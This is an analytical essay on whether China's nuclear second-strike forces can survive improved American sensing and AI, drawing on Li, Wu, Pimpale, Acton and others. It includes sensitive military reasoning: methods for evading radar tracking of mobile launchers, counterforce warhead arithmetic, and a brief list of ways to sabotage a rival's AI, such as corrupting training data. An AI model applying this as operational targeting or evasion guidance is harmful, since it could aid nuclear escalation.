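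In the earlier *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu called the Chinese approach "first strike uncertainty". China aims to keep an opponent unsure whether a disarming strike would succeed completely, which is easier than guaranteeing that some weapons survive. An attacker with a 36 percent chance of complete success still faces a 64 percent chance of retaliation. But the approach depends on the attacker's doubt, which better sensing reduces.

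In a 2019 talk on the same model, *Merits of Uncertainty*, Wu said that China had put political control of its weapons ahead of their survivability. Wu also thought that China's wealth and technical skill made it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level. The new silo fields, discovered after the talk, make that forecast more credible.

### Li's analysis of mobile missiles

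In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, examined whether the United States could destroy about 20 launchers for the DF-31, then China's new mobile intercontinental missile. Li first assumed that the United States knew each launcher's location when it fired its own missiles. A submarine-launched missile takes 14 minutes, or 0.23 hours, to fly 4,000 kilometers. In that time, a launcher moving at *v* kilometers per hour can travel up to *R* = 0.23*v* kilometers, so when the missile arrives, the launcher is somewhere within a circle of area π*R*².

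China had an average of 0.17 kilometers of standard road per square kilometer. A 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher within *r* = 2.875 kilometers and so covers 5.75 kilometers of road. The number of warheads needed for each launcher is therefore

*n* = 0.17π*R*² / 2*r* ≈ 0.0049*v*²

Where roads are very dense, the attacker has to cover the whole circle, which takes about twice as many.

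| Launcher's speed | Warheads needed, average roads | Warheads needed, very dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

Even at 80 warheads per launcher, attacking 20 launchers would require 1,600 warheads, and the United States then had 1,632 submarine warheads of this type. Li concluded that movement alone could not protect so few missiles once an enemy had found them. A larger force changes this result, because attacking 100 or more launchers in this way could use most of the deployed American warheads.

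Li then considered whether the launchers could avoid being found, by moving in peacetime, without warheads, and hiding at new sites. The threat was a planned American system of 21 radar satellites that would detect moving vehicles. Each could watch a given point for about 13 minutes before the next took over. Li found several ways to interrupt the tracking:

- **Roadside cover.** Buildings 10 meters high and 3 meters from the launcher block the radar's view below an elevation of 51 degrees. The radar also cannot detect vehicles when it is above 70 degrees. Li estimated that it would have about a 24 percent chance of seeing the launcher.
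- **Turning.** Radar of this kind detects motion toward or away from it. A launcher driving across the beam disappears for 36 to 100 seconds, and at a busy intersection the radar may then be unable to tell it from other vehicles.
- **A flat-sided cover.** Panels that deflect the radar beam make the launcher look smaller. Reducing its apparent size from 10 square meters to 2 raises the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50, and reducing it to 0.2 raises the number to 200.

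Li judged a system of 200 satellites too expensive, but small satellites have since become cheaper, so cost is now less of an obstacle. Li also did not model drones flying inside Chinese airspace or sensors hidden beside roads. Other changes favor China. The analysis assumed that China had about 20 mobile missiles and would lack effective early warning for 10 to 15 years, but China now has more mobile missiles and better early warning.

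### What Chinese officials and strategists say

China's official statements about its arsenal are general. In its April 2026 report to the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chinese government said that it keeps its forces at a "moderate level of alert" and raises the level when the country faces a nuclear threat. In a 2025 white paper, it repeated its no-first-use pledge and said that it keeps its nuclear capabilities at the minimum that national security requires, but it has never said how large that minimum is. Officials have called the Pentagon's claims about the arsenal exaggerated, but they have not denied building the silos.

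China's 2015 white paper on military strategy prioritized early warning, command and rapid response as ways to improve the survivability of its nuclear forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. That would be a large exception to China's no-first-use pledge, and it suggests that the officials took the threat from conventional precision weapons seriously.

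Chinese scholars and military writers are more specific. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China & Nuclear Arms Control* (2009) summarizes an article in which Li and a coauthor said that China was under pressure from American space-based radar and missile defenses and from the transfer of American missile submarines to the Pacific. Wu (2015) argued that even a small missile defense could cancel out an arsenal as small as China's, and that China could not predict how far the defenses would grow because Washington refused to limit them.

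CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), an American study of Chinese texts, found that these complaints share the idea of a relationship in which China is weaker overall but neither side can prevent the other from retaliating. According to the texts, this relationship lasts only if both sides refrain from undermining it. American governments have avoided saying whether they accept such a relationship. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who thought something must be "seriously wrong" if Washington could not answer such a simple question.

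Not all Chinese strategists are worried. Wang Xiangsui, a retired senior colonel, told a closed meeting that 20 years of work on tunnels and other defenses had made an American first strike increasingly uncertain, as Liu reported in the *South China Morning Post*. At the time, outside analysts still estimated that China had only 200 or 300 warheads.

### How China has responded

**More warheads and silos.** The new silos, which are about 3 kilometers apart, are easy for satellites to see, so they do little to counter better sensing. But they make a disarming strike harder by giving the attacker more to destroy. Attacking each of the 320 silos with two warheads would take 640 warheads. By Press's figure, two warheads have a 96 percent chance of destroying a silo, so about 13 silos would survive on average. The attacker also cannot be sure which silos hold missiles, and the silo fields are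 beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. But silos cannot move, so the more China relies on them, the more reason it has to fire before incoming warheads land. The silos are also likely to affect American strike plans, which normally include an opponent's nuclear forces.

**Mobility.** The newer DF-31AG launcher handles rough ground better than its predecessor, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict a launcher's position from a road map. China has also built more bases for mobile missiles. The main new risk comes from the DF-26, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. American forces hunting conventional DF-26s in a war could accidentally destroy nuclear ones. Kristensen and colleagues also warn that the United States could mistake a conventional DF-26 launch for a nuclear one.

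**Quieter submarines.** Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first boats in China's current class of missile submarine, the Type 094, were two orders of magnitude louder than the quietest American and Russian submarines. If that refers to sound power, a sensor could detect them at about ten times the distance in the simplest case. Later boats are probably quieter. Some experts expect the next class, the Type 096, to be as quiet as Russia's newest missile submarines, but it is behind schedule, and China is still building more Type 094s.

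All six submarines are based on Hainan Island, in the South China Sea, where the United States and its allies try to track them. Surface warships and aircraft usually escort them there. The escorts can drive off forces hunting a submarine, but they may also reveal roughly where it is. Even China's newest submarine-launched missile, the JL-3, cannot reach the continental United States from those waters. It could reach the northwestern states from the Bohai Sea, but a submarine from Hainan would have to travel most of the length of China's coast to get to the Bohai.

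Quieting also does not protect a submarine in port. On March 8, 2026, satellite images showed the entire fleet in port, with four submarines at the Hainan base and two at a shipyard. China has built a tunnel at the base that can shelter submarines, but an attacker can watch the entrance. Keeping more submarines at sea would help only if they carried warheads, which would require giving the navy custody of nuclear weapons in peacetime. Some American officials say this already happens on patrols, but nobody has confirmed it.

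**Faster warning.** Launch on warning protects missiles even when the attacker knows exactly where they are. The Pentagon believes China intends to adopt it, and cites the new silos, the early-warning satellites and exercises that rehearse it. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would hit in five minutes, and its commander ordered the crews to launch from where they were instead of evacuating. Silos suit this approach better than mobile launchers. In an older exercise that Li describes, a mobile missile took 27 minutes to prepare, almost twice the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine.

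Preparing to launch quickly creates a new danger that China could fire in response to a false alarm. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, recommends rapid response and high alert for land-based missiles but barely discusses false alarms, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Kristensen and colleagues do not think the evidence proves a formal change of policy. China may want to be able to disperse and launch its missiles quickly in a crisis without planning to fire on warning alone, and the United States and Russia have long kept similar options.

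### Does fear for survivability explain the build-up?

Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that American capabilities might push China to expand its force or adopt launch on warning. China began building the silo fields in 2020. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, studied Chinese-language debates and found that Chinese strategists increasingly saw American non-nuclear weapons as a threat to China's nuclear forces. These strategists also feared that the United States might use a few low-yield nuclear weapons in a regional war. Fravel and colleagues found limited evidence that China had changed its nuclear strategy and concluded that it was changing its forces to protect its second strike.

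The timing of China's response is harder to explain. If Wu is right, China's ability to retaliate was doubtful in 1984, 2000 and 2010, and its leaders accepted that for decades. Fravel and colleagues can answer that the rivalry had intensified and the regional conventional balance had shifted. But that answer makes the political relationship part of the cause, which brings their account closer to the main competing explanation.

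Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, distinguishes the technical reasons for the build-up from the political ones and concentrates on the political ones. Chinese documents give nuclear weapons a role in "strategic counterbalance", and Kristensen and colleagues, citing Zhao's work, say this could mean that Beijing expects nuclear weapons to affect the global balance of power. If so, making the arsenal safer might not satisfy Chinese leaders. Zhao also reports that Chinese officials have consistently said the United States and China should stabilize their political relationship before they take on nuclear issues.

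China may be expanding its arsenal to resist coercion or to practice it. Lyle Goldstein, writing for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, argues that China wants to avoid American coercion, especially over Taiwan. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review warned that a larger arsenal could let China coerce others. The silos fit either explanation, because a force that can survive a first strike makes it safer both to resist threats and to issue them. Weapons for regional use are better evidence of China's aims. The Pentagon says that China is probably seeking warheads below 10 kilotons and that the DF-26 missile would be suitable for delivering them. Such weapons add little to China's ability to retaliate against American cities, although they might be a response to American low-yield weapons.

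The claim that China wants parity can refer to the quality of its arsenal or to its size. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) said that China was on course to become a nuclear peer in quality, but its definition of quality includes survivable missiles and a secure second strike, so the claim is hard to separate from the explanation that China wants a survivable arsenal. The claim about size is weak, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

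China's fear that its forces would not survive a first strike therefore explains the kinds of forces it is building better than it explains their number or timing. Kristensen and colleagues also doubt that the silos have a single cause, and list prestige and missile defense among several. In 2025 the Pentagon reported that warhead production had slowed. Fear alone would not predict this, because American sensing kept improving, but a plutonium shortage or the corruption investigations in the missile force could have caused it, so the slowdown does not show how much fear drives the buildup.

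Very little of this evidence concerns AI. Li was writing about radar satellites in 2007, the latest case in Wu's model is 2010, and construction of the silos began before today's AI systems existed. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes growing uncertainty about AI in nuclear command systems, not about its use to find launchers. AI is therefore unlikely to have been a main cause of the build-up so far, though it could affect what China does next. Li warned that Chinese leaders might put warheads on their mobile missiles in peacetime if they believed American claims about tracking, even if the tracking did not work.

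## Whether an American AI advantage would last and whether it would be stable

A lead in AI could make the United States richer and its conventional forces stronger without letting it dictate to China. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that nuclear weapons limit what such a lead can achieve. A state that can retaliate can respond to pressure on its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. The outcome then depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run more risk. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet have little power to coerce it on issues it cares about. An AI lead would therefore have to let the United States defeat China's second strike to be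 decisive.

A country could try to prevent nuclear retaliation in three ways: destroy the weapons, cut the command links, or intercept the missiles after launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make any of these achievable against a major power. AI does not help a warhead reach a bunker 700 meters underground, and cutting command links may not stop retaliation. For example, British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister for the commander to open if Britain has been destroyed, and the letter may order a nuclear strike. Interception is difficult partly because decoys usually cost less than the interceptors needed to deal with them.

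Winter-Levy and Lalwani's most persuasive reason is that nobody can test a disarming strike. The attacker would have to hit silos, launchers and submarines together, at the first attempt. Trying out malware on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a war. A president who heard that AI had located every Chinese weapon would also have to believe that it had identified every decoy. China can create doubt about that with netting and dummy launchers, without matching American AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani do allow that the leader may have a temporary opening if AI improves much faster than rivals can adapt.

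### The case that AI could make a disarming strike affordable

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that second-strike forces have survived because defeating them costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the design, software and paperwork behind satellites, underwater drones and interceptors. The leading country could then build them in large numbers while its rival still paid the old prices.

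Suppose China can add a missile for $1 million and the United States needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. A hundred extra missiles cost China $100 million and the United States $1 billion, so China gains by building more. If interceptors fall to $100,000 each, the United States can stop the same missiles for $10 million, and China loses by building more.

Pimpale's example assumes that every interceptor hits and that the missile carries one warhead and no decoys. Elsewhere, Pimpale gives each of today's American interceptors a 55 percent chance of hitting. At that rate, six independent shots have a 99 percent chance of stopping one warhead.

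| Cost of stopping one extra $1 million missile | $10 million interceptor | $1 million interceptor | $100,000 interceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shot that always hits | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Six shots at 55 percent each | $60 million | $6 million | $600,000 |
| Six shots each at the warhead and two convincing decoys | $180 million | $18 million | $1.8 million |

At $100,000 per interceptor, the defense can fire six shots at a missile for less than the missile costs, but not if it also has to shoot at two decoys. The example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, while Pimpale's general forecast is tenfold. A tenfold drop would leave the interceptor at $1 million, which at best equals the price of the missile.

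**Physical production.** Pimpale supports the forecast with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on building and launching rockets. If AI did the first two kinds of work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Larger savings would have to come from manufacturing. Some are plausible, because a satellite component that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But in a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says that moving from prototypes to mass production is a major uncertainty, because much of the know-how is unwritten and hard to train an AI on.

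The essay puts a ground-based interceptor at about $3 million even with AI's help, though each could carry several devices for hitting warheads. The $100,000 figure matches its estimate for interceptors kept in orbit. Because these circle the Earth, most are out of reach of any given launch site at any moment. In Pimpale's illustration, stopping one missile takes 10,000 of them, and stopping ten fired from the same place takes 100,000, which would cost about $20 billion in total. Each extra missile at that site therefore costs the United States about $2 billion to stop. One surviving Chinese submarine with 12 missiles would require about $24 billion worth of interceptors, which a superpower could afford. A field of 100 silos that launched on warning would require about $200 billion, so the defense is affordable only if the first strike has already destroyed nearly all of China's missiles.

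Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could build a system for tracking submarines in two to four years, while its rival would need at least five to seven years to field new submarines, so the rival's submarines could be vulnerable in between. On land, Pimpale says, China could respond within months by covering patrol routes with metal mesh and opaque fabric and by deploying decoys. New satellites would probably give China enough warning to do so. Pimpale suggests avoiding this warning by secretly adding radar to a commercial network such as Starlink, but concedes that the secret might get out.

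Submarine detection is the weakest part of the case. Pimpale relies partly on detecting wakes by radar satellite, which fails against slow, deep submarines. Satellites with lidar, which measures reflected laser light, might detect a submarine within 200 meters of the surface, but not through cloud or ice. Pimpale answers that the attacker can wait for a clear day. But if three submarines were at sea and each had an independent 30 percent chance of clear sky above it, all three would be under clear sky at once less than 3 percent of the time, and any of them could dive deeper. Pimpale accepts that no single technology would be decisive and hopes to combine several. Pimpale is more optimistic than Sanchez, who expects only gradual gains from AI in passive sonar.

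Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version, because most launchers would be in their garrisons and few submarines would be at sea. China is vulnerable to such an attack because it keeps its forces on low alert, but exploiting that vulnerability requires little AI. Submarine-launched missiles on flattened trajectories, a well-understood technology, could arrive within 10 minutes. An attack on this scale would take months to prepare, and if China noticed, it could send its submarines to sea and disperse its launchers.

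### How long a lead would last

Rivals have usually copied the central invention behind an American offset faster than they have built forces to cancel its effects. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, but according to Lieber and Press in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), it had no truly survivable retaliatory force until the early 1960s. The American lead in tracking submarines also lasted for years after the Soviet Union discovered it. Precision guidance has since spread widely, and Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, describes states trying to field precise weapons cheaply and in large numbers.

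AI software may spread faster than any of these. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If that gap stayed constant and the United States took two years to build a sensor network, China would match the AI the United States had at the start after seven months, and could use it to design countermeasures during the remaining 17 months of construction. The gap could widen if AI speeds up its own development, or if laboratories stop losing secrets when researchers change jobs. China's industrial capacity could narrow it. An American lead in sensors, wartime data and quiet submarines would probably last longer than a lead in AI, because rivals cannot copy them as quickly.

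Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of the New START treaty, expects the lead in sensing to be temporary too. The United States dominates commercial imaging from space, but Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, calls that advantage "ephemeral". She predicts that the main nuclear powers will all lose the ability to hide their second-strike forces at about the same time, 20 to 25 years after 2021.

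The technology has already spread at sea. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Brookes (2026), the head of US naval intelligence, described a Chinese system called the Blue Ocean Information Network, which combines fixed and floating platforms, buoys, underwater drones and sonar arrays. Chinese underwater gliders measure temperature and salinity, which helps sonar operators predict how sound will travel. Some also carry listening devices, which suggests they have a role in hunting submarines.

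Horowitz described a related plan to use AI to combine data from the seabed, ships, aircraft and satellites, though much of it is still at the research and prototype stage. China is further along with underwater drones. It is testing two designs about 40 meters long with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometers, while the largest American one, the Orca, is 26 meters long and has a range of 12,000 kilometers. Horowitz expects the two countries' programs to look alike over the next 10 to 15 years, and thinks China could field new systems first because it has more industrial capacity and is more willing to deploy imperfect ones.

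Seif (2026), who commands the US submarine force, gave a more limited forecast in *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific*. Seif expects Chinese sensors to make American submarines easier to detect near choke points and in other important waters, without making the sea transparent. Seif made this forecast while arguing for more submarines and sensors, and public evidence cannot confirm how well the Chinese systems work.

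These systems mainly threaten the American attack submarines that would hunt Chinese missile submarines near China's coast, so they can protect China's second strike without exposing American missile submarines in the open ocean. This is a reason to doubt Gottemoeller's prediction that all the nuclear powers will become equally vulnerable.

### Why a temporary lead could be dangerous

Crisis stability depends on whether either side gains by striking first. The following hypothetical example shows how better counterforce could change that. A government thinks its enemy may be about to attack and puts the chance at *p*. Striking first would cost it *L*₁, because some enemy weapons would survive, and being struck first would cost it *L*₂. If both sides hold back, neither loses anything. Holding back therefore has an expected cost of *p* × *L*₂, and striking first looks better when

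*p* > *L*₁ / *L*₂

If *L*₁ is 0.9 times *L*₂, striking first looks better only when the government is more than 90 percent sure that an attack is coming. If better sensing and missile defense cut *L*₁ to 0.3 times *L*₂, the threshold falls to 30 percent.

The weaker side may also have more reason to strike, because being struck first would now do it more harm. Suppose China's threshold starts at 90 percent, and American improvements make being struck first 1.5 times as harmful to China. Its threshold then falls to 0.9 / 1.5, or 60 percent. Each government may also realize that the other has more reason to strike, and so raise its own estimate of *p*.

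The example leaves out other choices, such as negotiating or dispersing forces. It also assumes that a leader might accept 30 percent of an enormous loss. Most academics doubt this, according to Winter-Levy, but US policy has long favored limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If American leaders hold that view, sensing that falls well short of enabling a disarming strike could still make them more willing to attack.

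China can respond long before a crisis by building more weapons, as it is already doing. Acton argues in *Optimal Deterrence* that this starts a cycle. The United States aims its nuclear weapons at China's, so each Chinese addition leads it to want more warheads, which gives China a reason to build again. Acton thinks the United States is badly placed for such a race. It could deploy about 1,000 more warheads fairly soon, but further large increases would probably have to wait until the early 2040s. If Pimpale is right about AI and production costs, the United States could compete better than Acton expects, but China would then have even more reason to fear for its forces.

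Some ways of protecting a second strike make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy's examples are driving launchers faster, using radios less and giving lower-ranking officers the authority to launch. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to take risks with AI in their own nuclear systems. For example, a state might automate early warning to save time, but it would have to train the software on simulated attacks because there have been almost no real ones. If China expected missiles to arrive within 10 minutes, it would also have less time to recognize a false alarm.

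**Sabotage and preventive attack.** A country that is falling behind could try to slow the leader's AI. Pimpale lists methods ranging from disrupting supply chains and corrupting training data to bombing data centers, which would probably start a war. These methods work only before the leader has trained the systems that matter, so the lagging country would have to decide whether to act without knowing how dangerous the AI would become.

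China might take any of these steps if it believed, even wrongly, that the United States would soon be able to disarm it. China could see thousands of new satellites, but not improvements in how the United States analyzes data it already collects. It therefore could not check whether an American breakthrough had happened, and the United States would find it hard to prove that one had not. Horowitz's paper adds that people often overestimate a new technology in its early years. An American president who overestimated AI might order an attack that failed, and Chinese leaders who overestimated it might put their forces on hair-trigger alert unnecessarily.

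The need for secrecy also limits what the United States could gain from a real breakthrough. To coerce China with the new capability, the United States would have to convince Chinese leaders that it existed, and they would then start working on countermeasures.

### Whether to pursue counterforce or limit it

Lieber and Press accept that counterforce can cause arms races and dangerous alert postures, but still see a strong case for it. In their Belfer Center policy brief, they argue that counterforce could discourage an enemy from starting a conventional war, deter it from using nuclear weapons if it was losing, and protect American forces, allies and cities if deterrence failed. They also think restraint would achieve little, because the United States needs sensors and precision weapons for conventional war, and rivals will fear those whether or not Washington intends to use them against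 nuclear forces.

The benefits Lieber and Press describe are easier to obtain against North Korea than against China. In their 2023 paper for the Atlantic Council, they argue that threatening a disarming strike in retaliation is probably the best way to deter nuclear attacks by regional adversaries. To deter a massive attack on American cities by a leading nuclear power, they would instead threaten to retaliate against its cities, which they consider simpler and less destabilizing. The United States could make that threat without being able to find every Chinese launcher.

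The argument about restraint is convincing for radar satellites and drones, which American forces need to find ships and conventional missile launchers. It is weaker for systems with fewer conventional uses. Pimpale notes that a lidar network would be useful mainly for finding submarines, so building one would reveal an intention to threaten second-strike forces. The United States could give up that network, or stop following Chinese missile submarines, and keep most of its conventional strength.

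Acton instead proposes that the United States stop targeting its adversaries' nuclear forces, command systems and leaders, announce that it has done so, and target only conventional forces and war industry. This would remove the main reason for matching China's build-up, and Washington could do it without waiting for a treaty. But China could not verify the change, and the United States could reverse it during a war.

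Gottemoeller warns that once states can no longer hide their second-strike forces, they will have to keep them all on high alert or risk losing them. States could respond with better decoys and defenses, but Gottemoeller also wants them to negotiate, and suggests three kinds of agreement:

- **Sanctuary.** States would promise not to target one another's second-strike forces.
- **Predictability.** They would exchange information about those forces and improve secure communication between leaders.
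- **Limits on technology and weapons.** Gottemoeller admits that the history of controlling technology "is not encouraging".

A sanctuary for missile submarines would be hard to monitor, because an American submarine hunting Chinese attack submarines might appear to be hunting missile submarines. Pimpale considers caps on satellite constellations, interceptors and the computing power used for military research. Satellites are easy to count, but a single satellite can serve farmers, shipping companies and armies. Computing power is harder to monitor, since the chips used for military research can also do civilian work.

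Interceptors are the best candidate for a limit, because they have few other uses and the attack Pimpale describes depends on having a great many of them. But the United States is pursuing a large missile defense system, Golden Dome. Acton thinks that Washington would almost certainly reject limits on missile defense and that China might not limit its offensive weapons in return.

Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign any treaty that helped only its rival. But if the American lead is temporary, Washington has a reason to negotiate while it still has something to offer. That reason would be stronger if Gottemoeller were right that American submarines will become vulnerable too, but the evidence for this is weak. China, which has consistently rejected arms control and is still expanding its arsenal, has its own reasons to refuse.

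Smaller agreements are more realistic. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, nuclear-armed states have not yet held sustained talks on how to put that principle into practice. Horowitz's paper also suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. It would give the two countries a way to explain a drone accident before either mistook it for an attack, and neither would have to give up any weapons.
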